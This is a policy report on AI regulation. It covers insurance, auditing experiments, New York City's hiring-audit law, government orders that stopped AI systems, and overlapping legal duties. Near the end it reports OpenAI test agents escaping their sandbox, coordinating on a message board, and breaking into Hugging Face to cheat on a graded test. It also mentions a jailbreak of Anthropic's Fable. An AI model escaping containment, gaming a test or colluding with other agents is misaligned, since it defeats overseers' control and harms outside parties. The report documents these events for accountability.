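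The developer in the earlier example has too few assets to pay for a $10 billion disaster, so it skips a $40 million precaution that would save it only $12 million in expected damages. A law could require the developer to insure against the full $10 billion.

- If the insurer can verify the precaution, a fair premium equals the expected harm, which is $100 million without the precaution and $40 million with it. The developer saves $60 million and takes the precaution.
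- If the insurer cannot verify it, the premium is the same either way. The precaution now saves the developer nothing, so it has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

Insurers' record in other industries is mixed. Some have enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. Others have underpriced their policies to win business, or encouraged customers to avoid liability by complying superficially or hiding information.

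Trout uses these cases and economic theory to predict where insurers would help most. Insurers could help only a little with accidents that hurt a firm's own customers, because firms already lose sales if their products seem dangerous. They could help more with catastrophes that hurt other people, because the market puts less pressure on firms to prevent those.

Trout recommends requiring a few major developers of frontier AI to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to want the other developers inspected. A developer could not shop around for a lenient insurer or use one that it wholly owned. Trout thinks such a mutual is unlikely to form unless the government intervenes.

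This is a prediction, and nobody has tested it on frontier developers. Trout also works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research. The biggest difficulty is setting the price. A car insurer can learn from thousands of crashes a year which drivers cause them, but an insurer of AI catastrophes would have no past claims to learn from. Its premiums would depend on its inspectors' judgement, and with only one insurer there would be no competitor's price to compare them with.

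### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Inspectors and auditors may also have a reason to hide what they find. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of one remedy in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state had required certain highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator.

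Auditors needed a certificate, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose the certificate for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had not taken.

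The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The other plants kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning |
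| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 or 40,000 for the rest |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, which showed how often auditors there lied. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit. The colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where an invented number is unlikely to attract attention.

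Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest firms.

The plants also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues think the readings were genuine. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution.

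The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reduction in pollution, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest audits apparently changed a plant's behaviour only when a bad report was likely to bring a serious penalty.

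Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They tested all the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. However, auditors' pollution readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors. Gujarat began to require random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

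Under the Illinois audit law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, which was also the main weakness of Gujarat's old system. Illinois could instead collect the fees in a fund and assign the auditors itself. But few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, and a new auditor would need a long time to understand its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when learning about a client is expensive.

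Checking an auditor's work by repeating it is harder for AI than for chimney emissions. Two honest teams that test the same chimney ten days apart should get similar readings, but they could easily disagree about whether an AI developer's safety plan is adequate. Repeat checks would work better for simpler questions, such as whether a developer ran a promised test before release or how often a model helped with dangerous requests.

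### What New York City's law produced

New York City's audits of hiring tools produce numbers that another auditor could check, but the audits were hard to find. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 for the audit results and notices that Local Law 144 requires. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined job applicant might. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

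Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in the city, and 14 of those had published an audit. This does not show that the other 95% broke the law, because an employer needs an audit only if its tool carries enough weight in its decisions, and the employer judges that for itself. Two employers could use the same software, and only one of them might need an audit. The share of covered employers that had published an audit would be about 5% if all 267 used a tool that the law covers, and 100% if only the 14 did.

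Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have hidden the report so well that the students missed it. It may also have seen a bad result and kept it secret. A missing notice is even weaker evidence, because an employer can send the notice directly to applicants. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

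In the audits that employers did publish, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the usual warning level for discrimination. This does not show that hiring tools in the city were fair, because employers with worse results had a reason not to publish them. Fines for not publishing add up to at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

A later study found problems in the audits themselves. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Many lacked information about applicants' sex or race, which can change the result. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.83. Another 50 applicants do not state their sex, and 15 of them pass. If all 50 are women, the ratio is 0.72, below the warning level.

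Gerchick and colleagues also criticise the audits' measures. Audits of scoring tools measure only who scores above the median, so an employer that interviews the top tenth of applicants could reject nearly all the women without a low ratio appearing in its audit. Some employers also posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results disappeared.

The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The comparison does not cover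 companies that had published no audits.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department had not investigated why it received so few complaints.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to do this, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it did. Until the city looks for such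 violations, an employer that wrongly decides it needs no audit is unlikely to get caught.

None of this work shows whether the law reduced discrimination. That would require data on the hiring tools of employers that published nothing, and on what happened to applicants before the law took effect.

### Frontier audits and intent-based laws

Required audits of frontier developers have even less of a record, since the duty in Illinois does not begin until 2028. Illinois will probably avoid the problem New York City had with companies deciding that they were exempt. The Illinois law applies to developers above set levels of revenue and computing power, which leaves much less room for that decision, and people will notice if one of the biggest developers publishes no audit summary.

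There is also no evidence yet on whether intent-based AI laws reduce harm. The Texas act has not led to a public case, so researchers have no penalties to study. The threat of a penalty might still deter some people, and researchers could look for this effect by comparing hiring tools in Texas and another state before and after the act began. But Texas does not require employers to publish their hiring tools' results. Even if the gap between men and women narrowed, it would be hard to tell whether fewer managers had wanted to discriminate or the software had improved.

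### Rare and very large harms

None of these methods can directly measure whether a law makes an AI catastrophe less likely. Suppose an experiment like the one in Gujarat compared a rule that left each developer with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe with one that reduced it to 0.4%. To detect the difference by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 3,000 years of data under each rule, counting each developer's years separately. With ten developers split evenly between the rules, that would take 600 years, and about 42 catastrophes would be expected in that time.

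A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If ten developers went five years without a catastrophe, the yearly risk for each could still be almost 6%. A regulator could therefore believe for years that its audits were working when they were not.

The 45 device makers were leading companies, and most could expect to survive a lawsuit and pay the damages. Their response is therefore weak evidence of how liability would affect a developer that could cause far more harm than it could pay for. The jaw implant case is closer because the maker went bankrupt. Claimants then pursued a supplier, and other suppliers left the market, which is a different result from making the implant safer.

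Researchers can still test whether audits are accurate. Each frontier developer runs many safety tests, so a regulator could choose 20% of them at random and have a second team repeat them, as the colleges did in Gujarat. The repeat tests would produce useful data within a year, even with only a few developers. They would show whether the reported results were accurate, but not whether the tests measured the right dangers.

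## What happened when governments did stop an AI system?

Governments have stopped AI systems, mostly under laws written for other purposes. In the four cases in the table, only California, which suspended Cruise, used a power designed for the kind of system it stopped.

| Case | Trigger | Time from trigger to stop | What the order covered | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
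| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | A report of a way around Fable's safeguards | One day | Access by foreign nationals | Both models, for everyone | Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | A data leak and suspected privacy violations | 11 days | Personal data of people in Italy | ChatGPT in Italy | Access returned after four weeks |
| Cruise's driverless taxis, 2023 | A taxi dragged an injured pedestrian | 22 days | Driverless permits in California | Cruise's driverless cars nationwide | Cruise never regained the permits |
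| Everalbum's face recognition, 2021 | Misleading claims about users' photos | Years | Models built with those photos | The same models | Permanent deletion |

### One day in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block requests that might help a cyberattack. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations that defend important software could use it.

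Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive mentioned it on 11 June during a White House call about something else, and that officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary.

Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the government spent hours, starting early that day, trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company was told in a 1 p.m. phone call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. The Commerce Department's formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access at about 10 p.m.

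According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials feared that the jailbreak would give anyone access to Mythos's hacking abilities. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks.

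### How a ban on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence to export a particular item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. The requirement applied even inside the United States, because US law can treat giving technology to a foreigner there as exporting it to their home country. The letter did not order Anthropic to shut anything down, and US citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept their access.

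Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign users from Americans. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality. Business customers were even harder to check, because a company's software may pass on requests from foreign staff without anyone logging in to Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for such hidden connections. The order took effect at once and threatened criminal penalties. Anthropic risked prosecution if it missed a foreign user but broke no export rule by cutting off an American, so the safest way to comply was to cut off everyone.

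Officials may have wanted the full withdrawal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they knew a ban on foreigners would force it. This inference is reasonable because they had demanded a full withdrawal a few hours earlier.

Commerce later wrote a narrower order. On 26 June it let approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organizations at around 100. They were on a list, so Anthropic could check whether a customer was approved.

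### Was the order lawful?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule requiring a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. That rule is a poor basis for the order, which also covered Canadians and Britons.

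A more basic objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. The user sees the model's answers but never its weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The US House had also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

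Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that giving access to a model might amount to handing over the technology. A foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the rule on releases to foreigners inside the US exempts the finished form of ordinary software, even though skilled engineers can sometimes work out the original code from it. Rozenshtein still considered the government's authority plausible, partly because some of the model's answers might count as controlled information.

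No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The case ended after access returned, according to Spencer Fane, its lawyers' firm, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Was it justified?

Amazon reported that Fable had found several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code.

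The government has given much less detail in public to support its case. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the problem (*They screwed us*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the government disclosed no specific finding.

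Anthropic had a stake in the result of its tests, but other people can try the same tasks on the same models. If the results hold, withdrawing Fable did little to stop attackers, who could have used something else. This matters more than whether the jailbreak worked, because an order that prevents little harm is justified only if the risk is very high.

Anthropic made this argument to officials on 12 June. They could hardly have checked it in an afternoon, so a temporary order was defensible while they were unsure. It became harder to defend with each day that passed, because trying a few prompts on other models takes less than 18 days.

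Politics also made the order harder to trust. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment. But an administration official told Axios that the government singled out Anthropic because no other company's models had reached the level of Mythos. That could justify controls on Mythos, but the public evidence does not show that this jailbreak gave anyone Mythos's abilities.

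### What changed before access returned

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is unclear why the old safeguards had justified an emergency order.

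The government also obtained promises that went well beyond the jailbreak. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Ten days before the shutdown, the president signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for testing models before release. The programme is less voluntary than it looks, since Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

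### The effect on programmers

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the shutdown as a natural experiment. It followed 297 developers who had used Fable on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. It measured how often proposed changes to a project were accepted ("merged") within seven days.

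The 297 developers switched models almost immediately. While Fable was available, 82% of their proposed changes named it as the model they had used. During the shutdown, less than 1% named Fable and 75% named Opus 4.8. Their merge rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable than without it, and the 95% confidence interval was from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect could be zero. They proposed about five changes a day before, during and after the shutdown.

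These developers lost little because they had a good substitute from the same company. They had also used Fable for only three days, which is not long enough to come to depend on it. The merge rate is also a crude measure. Before Fable's release, the developers were already merging about 93% of their proposals, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of proposals, 95% were merged by the person who wrote them, so a merge mostly shows that the writer was satisfied.

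Hua's results don't cover the security teams that lost Mythos 5 for two weeks or the businesses that had built the models into their operations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that some of these businesses had to stop in the middle of a task. It also describes a loss of trust abroad. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

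### Italy and ChatGPT

OpenAI faced a similar order in 2023, but could comply more narrowly. On 20 March a software bug exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante cited the leak and also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on so much personal data, told people too little about it and did not check users' ages.

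The Garante acted before hearing from OpenAI, but gave it 20 days to report what it would do. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March and refunded subscribers. ChatGPT cannot answer users without processing their data, so this order also led to a shutdown. The shutdown covered only Italy because OpenAI could identify most Italian users by their internet addresses. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, remained available.

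On 11 April the Garante set written conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to its use in training, and ask users to confirm their age. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after making most of these changes. The Garante continued its investigation and gave OpenAI more time to introduce proper age verification.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for evading internet restrictions, such as Tor, which hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people quickly got around the block but lost some working time doing so.

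Later research casts doubt on the 50% figure. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same economists used data on more than 36,000 developers and found that less experienced Italian developers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi and colleagues, 2025) studied 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal and estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%, and that novices were among those who gained.

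The studies disagree about whether the block helped or hurt beginners. None of them had data on who had been using ChatGPT, or who kept using it through a foreign connection. If many Italians evaded the block, the measured effect is smaller than the effect of losing access to ChatGPT completely.

### Cruise's driverless taxis

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

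California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise first showed officials a video that ended before the dragging and did not provide the rest until 13 October. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection may have prevented officials from seeing it, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

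The suspension was precise because different kinds of driving already had separate permits. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, and its competitor Waymo continued to carry passengers. The DMV had also tried a milder measure in August, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine.

Two days after the suspension, Cruise chose to stop its driverless cars in every state. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that the cars were safe before it could get its permits back. Cruise cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff. General Motors, which had invested more than $10 billion, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. The suspension probably hastened that decision, but Cruise might have failed anyway.

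### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy models. One was Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, used some of the photos to develop face recognition technology for other businesses, and kept photos after users closed their accounts.

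A settlement that became final in May 2021 gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A fine alone would have let the company keep them. The FTC reached similar settlements with the weight-loss company WW in 2022, over an app that collected children's data, and with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies to delete the images and any models made from them.

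A company cannot get a deleted model back, but it can build another from data it obtained properly. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that did not use the photos. Deletion may therefore have cost the company little, though no figure is public. A frontier developer could lose far more, because it might have to delete a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train over one improperly obtained dataset that made up a tiny part of the training data.

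The FTC mostly relies on the company to report honestly that it has deleted everything. The process is also slow. Everalbum had started using the photos to develop face recognition in 2017, almost four years before the order.

### Speed, precision and evasion

Anthropic and OpenAI, which ran their models on servers they controlled, took hours at most to switch a system off. Nearly all the delay came before the order, while officials gathered facts and decided what to do. California could have acted sooner if it had seen the whole video on the first day. Prompt and truthful incident reports might shorten this delay, which a kill switch does not affect.

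How precisely an order could be applied depended on whether the company could check who or what it covered. OpenAI could estimate which country a user was in, and Cruise knew which cars had no driver. Anthropic could not check nationality, so the order it received, though narrowly worded, had the broadest effect of the four. A government that wants a partial shutdown needs to find out what the developer can distinguish before writing the order, or require the developer in advance to maintain the ability to make the necessary distinctions.

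People in Italy could still reach ChatGPT by appearing to be in France, but this workaround failed for Fable because its shutdown was broader. Users, including criminals, could still switch to another model, as Hua's developers did. A shutdown therefore protects the public only to the extent that the alternatives are less dangerous.

### Notice and a chance to respond

Anthropic had the least formal protection of the four companies. It received no written account of the evidence before it had to act, and it knew of no published test that it had failed. OpenAI also had to act first, but it received written reasons and then a list of conditions. The companies that settled with the FTC had time to negotiate.

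On 18 June four members of the US House wrote to the Commerce Department to ask when it had first raised its concerns, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what would have to happen for the controls to be lifted (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Five weeks later two of the signatories, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act. Emergency orders under the Frontier Act would have to include answers to most of the questions in the letter.

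The need for speed does not fully explain the lack of process, because the government could have issued the order on 12 June and sent Anthropic its evidence the following week. Court review may not make up for that lack, since a short shutdown can end before a judge rules on it, as Legion's abandoned lawsuit shows.

### Systems that did not resist

All four companies obeyed the orders, and none of their systems tried to stop them, so these cases provide no evidence about whether an order would work against an AI agent that resisted. They also do not show how much harm the orders prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened without them.

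Perez used two language models to classify a larger set of 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. The models classified about 80% as cases in which nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, legal authority was the missing element for most kinds of harm. For AI agents and physical harm, it was mostly the technical means. The classifications depend on public reports, which often leave out what a company could have done.

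The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents was closer to the difficult case. Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the intrusion without a government order, but did not know where it had come from. OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents.

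## How can one firm fall under all three at once?

Suppose a developer in California earns $6 billion a year from a frontier model and has spent $15 billion on AI over the past three years. It also sells a hiring assistant built on that model. A hotel company uses the assistant to score applicants for jobs in Texas, Illinois, New York City, Colorado and Ireland, and automatically rejects everyone below a certain score.

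The table lists the two companies' main duties as of early December 2026.

| Status | Place | Developer | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Texas | Do not build or sell the assistant with intent to discriminate | Do not use it with that intent |
| In force | Whole US | Take reasonable care not to injure people | Justify any disparate impact as necessary for the job |
| In force | Illinois | No AI hiring duty | Avoid discriminatory effects; tell applicants about the AI |
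| In force | New York City | No duty | Get a yearly independent bias audit, publish the results and notify applicants |
| In force | California | Publish and follow a safety plan; report serious incidents | No jobs there |
| In force | EU | Document the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Let applicants contest fully automated rejections, under data protection law |
| 1 January 2027 | Colorado | Tell the employer about the assistant's uses and limits | Notify applicants, explain rejections and offer human reconsideration |
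| 1 January 2027 | New York State | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents | No duty |
| 2 December 2027 | EU | Assess the assistant before sale | Oversee it, keep logs and tell applicants |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an auditor every year | No duty |
| Proposed | Congress: Frontier Act | Hire an auditor and a licensed assessor; obey emergency orders | No duty |
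| Proposed | Congress: Kill Switch Act | Maintain a shutdown capability; report incidents; obey orders | No duty |

The developer already faces liability in the US, and the European Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw its model. From 2028, Illinois will also require it to have an auditor.

The current Illinois rule for employers comes from a 2024 amendment to the state's Human Rights Act. Unlike the Texas act, it covers effects as well as intentions. If the assistant passes women at 70% of the rate for men, the hotel company could violate the Illinois rule without violating the Texas act, even if it uses the same software and pass mark in both states.

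### Roles, objects and places

One company can have several legal roles. If the developer screened its own applicants with the assistant, it would take on the employer's duties too. If the hotel company sold the assistant under its own name, the EU would treat it as the provider. In the United States, the developer could also have to defend an ordinary discrimination suit over its customers' hiring. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge let a rejected applicant sue a software vendor as the agent of the employers that used its screening tools.

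The laws also apply to different things. Illinois's audit will cover how the developer manages its frontier models, while the EU's assessment covers the hiring assistant built on one of them. Colorado's right to an explanation applies to a single decision, and Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold applies to the whole company.

A single update can have several legal effects. Suppose the developer replaces the underlying model in March 2028. California law would require it to publish a report on the new model. If the assistant was on sale in the EU before December 2027, it was probably exempt from the high-risk rules, but a significant change to its design would end the exemption. The hotel company can probably keep relying on a New York City audit that is less than a year old, even though the auditor tested the old version.

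A firm can also fall under the laws of several places at once. Suppose a woman in Denver applies for a remote job attached to the hotel company's Manhattan office. Colorado's law could entitle her to an explanation, and New York City's law requires an audit of the tool, but the company doesn't have to send her the city's notice because she doesn't live there. The developer, even if it stays in California, is covered by the Texas act if Texans use its product and by the EU's act if people in the EU use its system's output.

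Congress could remove some of the entries in the table. As introduced, the Frontier Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). A summary that Representative Trahan's office released in November describes a bill that would instead preserve stricter state laws, but no new bill text had followed by the end of that month.

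### What one set of documents can cover

The two companies can reuse much of their paperwork, though each document leaves something undone.

| Document | Where it helps | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan for the frontier model | California, New York State, Illinois and the EU's rules on systemic risk | Illinois's independent audit |
| Test of pass rates by sex and race | New York City's audit, the EU's technical file and discrimination suits | An independent auditor, if the developer ran the test itself |
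| Description of the assistant's uses and limits | Colorado and the EU's instructions for employers | An explanation for each rejected applicant |
| Logs | EU record-keeping, incident reports and the defence of a lawsuit | People who oversee the system and reconsider decisions |

The companies would save work by hiring the New York City auditor first and using the results elsewhere. The city's rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers, but the hotel company can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

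The safety plan has little in common with the hiring tests, since it covers biological weapons and stolen models but not how many women the assistant rejects. No document can replace a working shutdown capability. In Texas, a written policy against discrimination doesn't settle whether the firm intended to discriminate, because one incriminating email could outweigh it.

Incident reports are the hardest to combine, because the deadlines differ. California allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents but only 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. New York State's law will allow 72 hours. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer could write one report to meet the shortest deadline and update it later, but would still have to check whether the incident met each law's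 definition.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Something similar has already happened to OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several of its models could hack. It intended the agents to work separately, without internet access, on software that was part of the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products, and that most of the harmful activity came from a research model the company did not plan to release.

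Some agents got online anyway. They exchanged findings on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for information about the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack.

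The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answers they needed but believed that a grader would check how they had found them. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

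- In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.
- On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident. It closed some of the gaps, and the tests resumed.
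- On 11 July, the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.
- On 19 July, OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network. It connected this to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI says that the people handling the 5 July incident did not know how significant the message board was. OpenAI said in its August report that it learned of the attack from its own alert on 19 July, but California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company found out only when Hugging Face informed it.

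### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

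One of the state's two claims is for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a community. A factory that fouls a town's air is a typical case. The state doesn't need to identify a particular victim's loss, and it can ask a court to order abatement, which means removing the hazard. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order requiring former paint companies to pay to deal with lead paint in older homes.

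A nuisance is usually a continuing condition, so OpenAI can argue that this one is over because it has ended the attack and repaired the weaknesses. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes other losses of control, including incidents at the Wikimedia Foundation and on Australian government websites. If the allegations are true, the hazard is OpenAI's way of testing models, and ending one attack would not necessarily remove it.

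The other claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments when it did not. The state has to prove only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

California wants:

- an injunction that would change how OpenAI operates;
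- abatement of the nuisance;
- disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from the disputed practices;
- civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

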